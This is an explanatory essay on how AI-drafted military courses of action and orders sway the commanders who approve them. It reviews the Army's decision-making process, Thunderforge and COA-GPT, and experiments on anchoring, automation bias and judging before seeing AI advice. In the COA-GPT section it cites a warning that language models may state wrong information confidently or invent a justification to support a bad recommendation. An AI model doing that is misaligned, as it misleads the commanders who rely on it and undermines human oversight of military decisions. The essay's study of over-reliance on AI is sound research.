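# How AI-drafted plans and orders sway the commanders who approve them

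## How a draft becomes an order, and three ways it can sway the signer

Military commanders rarely write their own orders. A staff of officers works out what the unit could do, recommends one option and writes it up. The commander then approves the result, changes it or sends it back. In the last few years, parts of the US military have begun giving some of that drafting to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such programs are decision-support systems, meaning software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the formal choice to them.

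Commanders who formally make the choice can still be heavily steered. Psychologists have shown since the 1970s that people's judgements drift towards the first value or proposal they meet, and that people tend to keep the option they get by doing nothing. A commander looking at a finished plan is subject to both tendencies. How much they matter depends a good deal on how staffs make plans.

### From mission to signed order

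The US Army plans with a seven-step routine called the military decision-making process. It is decades old and still current. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, calls it the primary planning process for division staffs.

Take an invented case. A brigade, a few thousand soldiers in several battalions, must hold a river crossing for two days while a larger force passes over it. The river has two bridges, and a ford some way downstream. The division, the headquarters above the brigade, sends the mission 36 hours before it expects the enemy. Under the Army's staff guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), the work then runs like this:

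1. *Receipt of mission.* The commander and staff work out how much time they have. They keep a third of it at most and leave the rest to the battalions, so the brigade has 12 hours to plan.
2. *Mission analysis.* The staff studies the division's order, the enemy and the ground, and writes down facts and assumptions. One of the assumptions is that the ford is too deep for vehicles.
3. *Course of action development.* The staff sketches several candidate plans. Each is a course of action, or COA. COA 1 defends from the far bank. COA 2 defends from the near bank, with explosives on both bridges. COA 3 puts a thin line at the bridges and holds most of the brigade back as a reserve.
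4. *COA analysis.* Staff officers war-game each COA against the enemy's likely moves.
5. *COA comparison.* They score the three against criteria such as casualties and flexibility, and recommend COA 2.
6. *COA approval.* The commander picks one, alters one or rejects all three.
7. *Order production.* The staff turns the chosen COA into an operations order, the document that instructs the battalions, and the commander approves that too.

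The commander approves a sketch of the plan and later the full order, and the two differ more than they seem to. The U.S. Army's *Planning*, an article on avoidable planning failures, describes the work in between as expanding a one-page sketch into a complete order. Under *ATP 5-0.2-1*, planners use their own judgement to fill in whatever nobody analysed earlier. The order also carries annexes on artillery, supply, engineering and many other subjects. Commanders normally do not sign these attachments, though the guide advises commanders to review them. Even in an all-human headquarters, commanders therefore take on trust a good part of what their battalions carry out.

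The staff also influences the commander's decision through scoring, because whoever sets the criteria makes part of that decision in advance. *ATP 5-0.2-1* warns that a crude point system can end up treating one gallon of fuel as equal to one casualty.

As a counterweight, doctrine calls for the commander to do a separate mission analysis while the staff does its own. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), this gives the commander something to compare the staff's work with. It is close to an independent first judgement, which a reviewer forms and records before seeing the proposal, though the handbook does not require the commander to record it. Staff officers who seriously disagree about the recommendation should also tell the commander.

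Real staffs don't follow the process this neatly. The 2015 handbook describes training rotations in which most units cut and pasted their daily orders from the headquarters above. Harrell reports that divisions in recent exercises tended to go straight from developing a COA to choosing targets, without war-gaming. The introduction to *ATP 5-0.2-1* also warns staff officers to expect long hours of work "reversed by a commander's instinct". A fair test of machine drafting has to compare it with staffs like these, not with the seven steps as printed.

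### What AI now drafts

Thunderforge is the larger of the two best-known US programmes. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, gave the AI company Scale AI a contract for a prototype that would include software from Anduril and Microsoft. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which run US operations in those regions. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted a system that could draft plans and operations orders, war-game COAs automatically and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. Those tasks correspond to steps 4, 5 and 7 in the river crossing example.

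Those were requirements rather than results, but some use has followed. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reported that Indo-Pacific Command would apply its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. In October 2026 the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) described the system as in use across both commands. It also relayed a claim that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The same figure appears in the title of a Scale AI advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, and the digest doesn't name the organisation that ran the test. Even if accurate, these results cover speed and quality and don't show how much commanders changed the plans.

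*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) gives more technical detail about an experimental planner of the same name from the Army Research Laboratory. Goecks and Waytowich tested it on a scenario resembling the invented one, in which a task force must cross a river using some of its four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. They ran the battle in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. A user supplies the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of units. Within seconds the software returns a COA with a name, a map and a short account of the strategy, plus one command for every friendly unit. The user can then ask for changes in plain language until satisfied.

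Goecks and Waytowich generated five courses of action with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each one ten times. After human feedback, the best version scored on average 3.4% below an expert human player. It also lost more friendly units than the expert, which the researchers attributed to COA-GPT giving each unit a single command at the start, while the human controlled the units throughout. COA-GPT used GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, so the score is a poor guide to what current systems could do.

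To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave COA-GPT the same two instructions as feedback every time. The first told both aviation units to engage the enemy's aircraft. The second reserved one bridge for the scout unit and split the other ground forces into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. COA-GPT followed both, which is good evidence that it follows corrections, but the test can't show whether a commander reading the draft would have thought of them.

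The instructions to the model require it to explain why every COA is feasible, acceptable and suitable, which are the tests a commander would want to apply. The user therefore gets the plan and the case for it from the same source. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, list this among the hazards of language models in command. They warn that a model can present wrong information confidently or make up a justification, making users more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

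COA-GPT remains experimental. In July 2026 the Army took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, so soldiers could generate and compare options with it. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the aim is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, and one of the next questions is how generative AI shifts the responsibilities of planning staffs. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system that was also given the task of building COAs, at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025.

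In the river-crossing brigade, the AI could now put three COAs, a scoring table and a recommendation on the screen within minutes of the division's order. The commander's own mission analysis takes as long as before, so unless somebody holds the draft back, the commander will probably read the AI's recommendation before having their own to compare it with.

### Anchoring, automation bias, aversion and defaults

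*Anchoring* is the tendency to adjust too little from a first value or proposal when making a later judgement. Expertise does not remove it. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and rolled a pair of dice to set the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to come up 3 or 9, but the participants rolled them themselves and had no reason to think the number was relevant to the case. Even so, sentences averaged a little over five months among those who rolled 3 and nearly eight months among those who rolled 9.

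A house's asking price resembles a staff recommendation more closely, since somebody presumably had reasons for it. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, Northcraft and Neale (1987) let estate agents walk through a house and study a full packet of data, and varied only the asking price. Agents given an asking price of about $66,000 valued the house at about $68,000 on average, while those given about $84,000 valued it at about $75,000. The asking price moved their valuations by thousands of dollars even though they had plenty of other evidence.

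*Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. It takes two forms: acting on a wrong output, and missing something because the machine did not flag it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both with students doing a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that prompted them when an event needed a response. Students with the aid caught only 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without the aid caught 97% of such events. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

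This is the risk military writers raise most often. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that automation bias replaces judgement with deference. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, fears that planners will rely on COA-GPT's numbers as the Pentagon relied on body counts in Vietnam. Both papers argue from history and theory, and neither can show how often this happens.

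People also err the other way, rejecting a machine's advice even when they should follow it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this *algorithm aversion* in 2015, after finding that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes would rather bet on a human forecaster, even one they had just seen do worse. In one experiment in their follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), about a third of participants chose to use a model when they couldn't change its forecasts, but about three-quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points. Almost as many chose the model when they could make only smaller adjustments. An editable draft gives a commander similar control, and being free to change any line probably makes the commander more willing to accept the rest.

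Finally, the *default effect* is people's tendency to accept whatever happens if they do nothing further. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, compared with 82% who stayed donors when they had to opt out. In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for an intervention that takes so little effort. Results varied widely, and some studies found no effect. The effect was stronger when the default looked like a recommendation, as a staff's preferred COA explicitly is, or felt like something the chooser already had.

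### When the draft is a whole plan

No one in these experiments was shown a plan. The lawyers chose a number, the students watched gauges, and the donors ticked a box. Applying the results to an operations order takes some inference, and the three pulls towards the draft don't all carry over in the same way.

Suppose an AI drafted the brigade's three COAs and recommended COA 2, and the commander signed it with nobody guarding the ford.

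It may have been anchoring. The commander read COA 2 and tried to improve it by moving a company from the northern bridge to the southern one and bringing the guns forward. Every change started from COA 2 and ended near it. A plan can change in dozens of respects, and a commander may work hard on three of them and never touch the others. This feels like thorough review, and in a sense it is. It can happen even when COA 2 contains no mistakes. The only way to detect the anchoring is to compare the signed plan with what the same commander, or a similar one, would have drawn on a blank map.

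Automation bias differs because it occurs only when the draft is wrong or incomplete. The commander might approve a bad fuel figure because the software usually gets fuel right. Or nobody might send a patrol to measure the water at the ford because the software raised no warning about it. This second form probably has more opportunities to occur in a plan than in a cockpit, because the students in the flight task at least knew which gauges existed, while no list exists of everything an order should mention.

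The default effect can occur even when the commander doesn't trust the machine. The commander may have preferred COA 3 but signed COA 2 because COA 2 was already complete, with its annexes. Under doctrine, if the commander rejects every COA, the staff starts development again, and if the commander alters one, the staff has to analyse the new version and make another recommendation. Nine hours into a twelve-hour allowance, that is a serious delay, and signing may well be the right call. Fast drafting could weaken the effect or leave it unchanged. If a fresh COA takes seconds, rejecting a draft causes little delay. If commanders use the time they save to move sooner, they will be as short of time as before, and signing the finished draft will still be the easy option.

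The three call for different remedies. A commander who sketches a plan before opening the draft has some protection against anchoring, but none against a wrong fuel figure. Checking the draft's sources helps catch that error but doesn't relieve time pressure.

Aversion makes it harder to judge how carefully a commander reviewed a draft from how much of it changed. A commander who saw the software route a convoy over a demolished bridge last week may throw out a sound plan today, and the extensive changes would look like careful review.

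### Counting what survives

Two ratios measure a draft's influence. *Draft survival* is the share of the draft's content that remains in the approved version, and *error survival* is the share of its errors that remain.

Suppose the AI's draft order for COA 2 runs to 1,000 words and contains 20 decisions, including which battalion holds which bridge, where the reserve waits and who may blow the bridges. It also has four errors. The grid reference for the aid station is wrong, the fuel figure is too low, a radio frequency is out of date, and the ford is listed as impassable when it is only knee-deep. The staff and the commander rewrite 600 of the words, fix the first three errors and move the aid station, but they leave the other decisions and the error about the ford unchanged.

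Draft survival is 40% when counted in words but 95% when counted in decisions (19 out of 20). Changing many words can leave the plan almost unchanged, so a survival figure means little unless readers know what was counted. A short instruction can also change much of the plan. The second instruction in the COA-GPT trials was a single sentence, and it sent most of the ground force to fight a different battle.

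Error survival in this example is only one in four, but the remaining error is a serious one. The ratio counts a stale radio frequency and an unguarded route equally, so errors need some weighting by consequence. Measuring it also requires knowing where the errors are, either because an experimenter planted them or because events exposed them. Draft survival is much easier to measure, but a high value isn't bad in itself, since a good draft should survive.

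Neither ratio measures the *frame*, which is the set of options, assumptions and omissions that a draft fixes before review begins. All three COAs in the example have the enemy coming over the bridges. The commander can choose freely among them and rewrite the chosen one completely without ever considering the ford. This draft states its assumption, so a reviewer could find it and a researcher could count it. If the draft had never mentioned the ford, there would be no line to strike out, and neither ratio would reflect the problem.

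The frame can also come from people. In the COA-GPT trials, the researchers typed in the terrain, a river with four bridges, and the software planned within that description. In the brigade, a tired intelligence officer could have ruled out the ford at step 2 without any software. Harrell advises human staffs to give a plan to a separate team, which will ask questions and spot refinements that the original planners no longer see after days on the same problem. This also helps with a machine's draft, provided the second team does not start from the same list of assumptions.

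## Pilots and dispatchers given a computer's flight plan

Airline crews sometimes have to replan a flight in the air, for example when a storm spreads across their route. The new route must be safe, avoid wasting fuel and still reach the right city. Because it is a complete plan made of many linked choices, the task is closer to a commander's than setting a prison sentence or pricing a house is. In the early 1990s, researchers based at Ohio State University tested what pilots do when a computer proposes that plan for them.

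In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a desktop planning tool and four simulated flights to replan. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each session lasted three hours, about half of which was training on the tool. The pilots thought aloud as they worked. One screen showed a map with current and forecast weather, and the other listed the fuel, distance and arrival time for each route under consideration.

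### Three versions of one tool

Ten pilots, picked at random, used each version. With the *sketching* version, a pilot built his own route by clicking navigation points one after another, while the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and times. The *constraints* version added a search function. The pilot set the most turbulence and rain he would accept, and the computer drew the shortest route within those limits. The *automatic* version had both tools, and when the flight loaded, the map already showed a suggested route that the computer had drawn to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

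The experimenters told pilots in the automatic group that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop a route of their own. No superior had endorsed the suggestion, and the pilots had everything they needed to plan an alternative. If the suggestion swayed them, it did so without the pressures of rank and deadline that a military headquarters would add.

### A sound suggestion that still narrowed the choice

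On the first flight, from Portland to Northbrook near Chicago, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across the route. All 30 pilots went north of the storms, but some left more room than others. The computer's route turned back towards the destination early, close to the forecast edge of the storm. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group took that route, as did nine of the ten in the constraints group. Only two of the sketching pilots came up with it themselves, and six stayed further north. The difference was statistically significant.

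Layton and colleagues considered the tight route and the wider ones equally reasonable, so nobody accepted a mistake. The sketching pilots started from a blank map, and the gap between their two in ten and the others' nine in ten is large.

The think-aloud records suggest how it arose. Pilots who sketched the route had to choose the next navigation point while north of the storm, so they zoomed in and could see how close the direct leg ran to the bad weather. Several began to wonder whether the forecast was right, and one said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." Of the 20 pilots who had the search function, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and judged it acceptable, without dwelling on that turn.

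The pilots who accepted the computer's route did check it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same 30 pilots, quotes one from the automatic group. He compared fuel and time, looked at the radar and the winds, considered the passengers' comfort, and concluded, "I really can't see any better way I could plan it right now."

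The early suggestion also made little difference to which displays pilots opened. Nine of the ten sketching pilots looked at the weather radar, as did nine of the ten in the automatic group. The only clear difference was that all ten sketching pilots opened the display of jet routes, the fixed airways between navigation points, while only five of the automatic group did. Both groups had the same forecast, but the sketching pilots used it to decide where to go next, while the automatic group used it to confirm that a line on a map looked clear. A log of which pages a commander opened before signing an order would probably not show this difference in how the information was used.

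The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they hadn't foreseen that this would happen on the Portland flight. They wrote that they had unintentionally behaved like their subjects in the automatic group.

### A poor suggestion

The computer gave bad advice on the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two large, severe storms that could easily have grown together. It treated the forecast as fact, so it counted the gap between the storms as clear air. When a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain, the computer produced a more sensible western route.

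The table shows how many pilots out of ten took the computer's route on the Portland and San Antonio flights, and how many plotted detailed routes in more than one direction. A sketching pilot who drew the computer's route unprompted counts as having taken it.

| Version | Portland: took the computer's route | Portland: plotted more than one direction | San Antonio: took the poor eastern route | San Antonio: plotted more than one direction |
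|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Constraints | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Automatic | 9 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The NASA report's summary says of the San Antonio result that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", but the numbers were four pilots and one. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.30, meaning that a gap this large would turn up roughly three times in ten even if the versions made no difference. The Portland result is much stronger evidence that the suggestion changed what pilots chose, though the San Antonio result is more useful for seeing how pilots come to accept a bad suggestion. Six of the ten pilots in the automatic group rejected it.

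The four who accepted it had given it some thought first. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group plotted routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew the western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence over its last third, and dropped it. They then went back to the computer's eastern route without asking what would happen there if the storms moved. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

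Layton and colleagues reasonably thought "overreliance" too shallow a word for this. These pilots looked for an alternative, but tested it harder than they tested the computer's suggestion. Their test also favoured the computer, which had drawn the eastern route specifically to avoid forecast turbulence, so an alternative was likely to look worse on that measure. A commander who compares a machine's preferred COA with the others on the machine's own scoring table could make the same mistake, even while working conscientiously.

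The result for the constraints group is harder to interpret because its pilots saw the bad eastern route only if they asked for no turbulence and no rain. One pilot asked for light turbulence and light rain, got the western route and took it. Three in ten of the whole group ended up on the bad route, but the share may have been higher among pilots who saw it suggested.

### What people get wrong by themselves

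Pilots who got no suggestion from the computer made mistakes of their own. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route built it one leg at a time, always picking the point that looked furthest from the nearest storm, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. Another sketched a route around the eastern side of the weather that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western one.

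The second flight, from Oakland to Joliet in Illinois, showed the benefit of the computer's help most clearly. The storm looked smaller to the south, but the southern route had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketching pilots never opened the wind display. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north, and so did nine of the ten in the constraints group, although seven in the constraints group hadn't opened the wind display either. They got a good route because the software had allowed for the wind. Trusting it without checking did no harm on this flight, but the pilots' behavior would have looked the same if the software had been wrong.

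On the fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, there were few plausible ways round a single storm, and the computer's suggestion made little difference. Seven pilots in the automatic group took its northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. Layton and colleagues propose that a suggestion may matter less when there are fewer options to search. If so, a draft should matter a great deal in an operations order, where there are many options.

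### The dispatchers

Airline dispatchers plan and amend routes from the ground, a job more like a staff officer's than a commander's. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, considered both groups together and concluded that a recommendation shown early in a person's work on a problem can change how that person assesses the situation and weighs the alternatives.

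Their abstract gives one conclusion for all 57 participants, so it doesn't show whether dispatchers accepted the San Antonio route more or less often than pilots did. It does support the view that the influence extends to people who plan routes for a living. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and their hours or type of flying.

### More explanation, less checking

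An obvious response is to have the software show the reasons for its recommendations. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, using a later NASA planner that recommends airports for aircraft unable to land where they intended. Twelve airline pilots played ground dispatchers, each working under time pressure to find diversions for six aircraft at once. In some scenarios the software showed only the recommended airport and basic facts about it. In others it added the chance of landing at the first attempt, and the fullest version also gave the reasons for that figure.

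When given more explanation, the pilots trusted the planner more and agreed with it more often. They also checked its recommendations less, even though the weather reports and airport charts were available throughout. Checking less did no harm because every recommendation was the best option the planner's risk model could find, but this also means the experiment can't show whether the explanations would have helped anyone spot a bad recommendation. The results suggest that a reviewer may treat a good explanation as a substitute for checking, which is a concern with planners like COA-GPT that write the justification along with the plan.

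### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The sketching pilots did their own thinking but never received a suggestion, so the experiment did not test what happens when people work out an answer before seeing the machine's. Designers use the term *cognitive forcing* for procedures that make people think a problem through before they can see or accept the machine's advice.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. One group recorded an answer, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. Another saw the recommendation first. A third worked without AI. GPT-4 drafted the recommendations, and Yan edited them so that half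 matched an expert panel's answer and half contained one plausible error. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and advised calling on students at random.

When the advice was misleading, trainees who had answered before seeing it went on to copy it completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for those who saw it first. The trainees who answered first also matched the experts on both plan and reason more often (53.5% compared with 37.3%). They did about as well as trainees who had no AI, while those who saw the bad advice first did clearly worse.

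Yan also invited the trainees who saw the advice first to reread the scenario after answering and keep or change their choice, much as in an ordinary review. They still copied nearly half of the misleading recommendations. The experiment had no matching group without this step, so the review may have helped a little, but it plainly didn't make up for seeing the advice first.

When the recommendations were sound, trainees who answered first scored 65.2% and the others 66.2%. This difference is well within chance, so it is not clear evidence that committing to an answer early makes people refuse good advice. If these averages are accurate, answering first lowers scores by one point when the advice is good and raises them by about 16 when it is bad, so it improves scores overall once more than about 6% of recommendations are misleading. The true threshold could be considerably higher, because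 Yan's confidence interval for the good-advice comparison includes a substantial loss. Yan also warns against reading the result as proof of equivalence.

A study of doctors gives some evidence of how much time the procedure adds. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 US physicians to use a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start of a diagnostic case or after writing down their own assessment. Physicians who wrote their assessment first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who started with the AI. The 57-second gap was not statistically significant. Six participants in the physician-first group hadn't followed the instructions. Without their cases, the gap grew to 92 seconds, about 15% of the AI-first group's time, and became significant.

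Overall accuracy was 82% when the physician went first and 85% when the AI did, again not a significant difference. Both were higher than the 75% that physicians scored with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored about 9% higher, which was a significant difference. This seems to conflict with Yan's result, but the two experiments tested different conditions. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI alone scored 87%, well above the unaided physicians. Relying on advice that accurate usually helps. But among the physicians who went first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12, so the advice sometimes led them to abandon a better answer.

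An earlier experiment also favours judging first. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, either with an AI's findings from the start or after making a provisional decision. Everett and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI advice persuades people more when they see it before making up their minds. The radiologists who had to decide first rated the AI less useful, so a headquarters that adopts this procedure could have trouble getting its officers to keep following it.

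### What carries over to a commander

The route planner of the 1990s was a search program with a map. It couldn't write prose or answer questions, and it always had the same blind spot about forecasts. A language model can make a wider range of errors and give fluent reasons for them. Yan's trainees read text of that kind, and a machine's early proposal swayed them as it had swayed the pilots, so the influence evidently doesn't depend on one type of software. It could be stronger or weaker in a headquarters, because none of these people had a staff to argue with or an enemy closing in.

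Like commanders, the pilots were experienced and free to reject a complete plan, but they could review it more easily. A pilot could see the whole route on one screen, draw an alternative and get its fuel figures immediately. A brigade commander who wants to test a different defence has to ask other people to work it out.

How detailed the first judgement is may matter as much as when it is made. On the Portland flight, one pilot in the constraints group looked at the radar and decided to go north before he asked the computer for anything. When it drew the tight northern route, he said it looked like about what he had in mind, and accepted it. He had chosen north independently, but all 30 pilots agreed on that. They differed on the next leg, where the sketching pilots had to commit to a route and he did not. Similarly, a commander who notes "defend from the near bank" before opening the AI's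 draft may be better placed to question its choice of bank, but the note would not help the commander notice the unguarded ford. A sketch that places units on the ground and marks each way across the river would be more likely to expose it.

That sketch takes time, and an extra minute or so on a diagnosis doesn't reliably indicate how much. The commander's separate mission analysis already covers part of the work. It is harder to ensure that the commander makes the sketch before encountering the machine's framing. If the staff consults the machine early, as happened in an Army War College game, the commander may get that framing from the staff's first briefing, well before any draft order arrives.

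The person can also influence the machine. Everett and colleagues had instructed their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. An AI given the commander's sketch may therefore repeat much of it, and the commander could mistake the repetition for a second opinion. The simplest safeguard is to keep the sketch out of the prompt until the AI has produced its own plan, and then have an officer compare the two.

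## Cadets and soldiers advised by a machine on targets

Researchers have also run experiments with military participants, though on targets rather than plans. In targeting, people have died both when operators trusted a machine too much and when they trusted it too little. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to a habit of defaulting to the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite mistake in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

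Military writers mostly worry about the Patriot kind of error. The experiments so far give them less support than they might expect.

### Friend or foe at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to decide whether aircraft on a screen belonged to their own country or to an adversary, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. The cadets did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds, five easier and then five harder. In the real rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide.

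The cadets first answered on their own. They then read a message containing a teammate's identification and their own first answer, and gave a final answer. The message described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomised the type of teammate, its description and whether its advice was right, so every kind of teammate was wrong about half the time. In one of the nine conditions, the cadets received no advice and their first answer was final.

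The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study, which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 from each of nine countries: Australia, Japan, South Korea, China, Russia, Sweden, France, Britain and the United States. For the comparison, Kahn and colleagues kept only the 702 who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer the AI had given in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer.

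| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted share when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last two rows show the same behaviour with different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all easier trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the AI was right and following it could not cause an error. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model of 870 trials in which the AI was wrong. Leaving out the trials in which the AI was right roughly doubles the rate. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, but the change of denominator accounts for most of the difference.

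The higher pair of figures is more useful to a headquarters because it estimates how often people follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. Cadets did so about one time in twelve (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and civilians nearly one time in five.

Those rates include participants who had already picked the wrong answer, and so had nothing to switch when the AI agreed with them. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%, barely better than chance. If the same proportions held in the easier trials, wrong advice would have changed about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the civilians'. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit. The practice scores also make the civilians look less gullible than the raw comparison does, since someone who is guessing has a decent reason to listen to a teammate.

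### Did the cadets also reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They also draw a conclusion that would be important but that their numbers don't support: whatever made cadets less likely to accept bad advice did not make them more likely to accept good advice.

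The researchers coded a trial as algorithm aversion when the AI was right and the participant did not switch. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, saw the AI agree and confirmed the answer would therefore count as averse. The paper describes a filter that would have avoided this problem by keeping only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the trial counts are too high for this filter to have been applied. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier AI trials and 702 civilians about 1,560. The reported totals are 516 and 1,592. Keeping only disagreements would have cut both roughly in half, because the advice was right or wrong at random.

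The aversion counts support the same conclusion. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, the researchers coded 229 of those 258 trials as aversion. For all 229 to be real disagreements, cadets would have had to misidentify almost nine in ten of those aircraft at first sight, but they had identified 77% correctly during practice. The 44–45% aversion figure must therefore include many people who agreed with the AI, and the online appendix gives no count of them.

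If first answers were again as accurate as in practice, about 59 of the cadets' 258 correct-advice trials would have begun with a mistake, and cadets accepted the correction in 29, or about half. Civilians would have begun with a mistake in about 382 trials and accepted the correction in 78, or about a fifth. On those assumptions, the cadets were considerably better at taking good advice, even though the published aversion rates are almost identical. This estimate is rough and can't replace the real count, because a dozen more or fewer correct-advice trials would change the cadets' result a lot. Still, the published percentages can't show that the two groups were equally averse, or that either group rejected good advice more readily than it accepted bad.

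The researchers partly acknowledge the difficulty, noting that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's first answer. But a person who didn't switch because they already agreed with the machine is a different case, since they didn't reject its advice.

The paper also gives two conflicting sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. In the text, cadets switched 6.5% of the time and civilians 11.6%, but in the descriptive tables the rates are 14% and 23%. Including the trials without advice, in which nobody could switch, would lower the tables' rates only to about 12% and 20%, so it doesn't explain the discrepancy. In both sets, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians, so that comparison is probably reliable.

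### What might explain the difference

Cadets switched almost twice as often when the message described the teammate as well tested (8.5%) as when it said the teammate was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the teammate was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Neither description mattered much among the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to the testing description as a sign of good calibration. Relying more on a well-tested teammate is a sensible habit, but it could not have helped the cadets here because the well-tested teammate was wrong just as often as the one still in testing.

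The researchers suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions explains much of the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. A larger study by Horowitz and Kahn gives the idea some support. Roughly as they had predicted, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. If the same pattern holds in the military, a short familiarisation course could make staff officers more likely to over-rely on AI than if they had taken no course.

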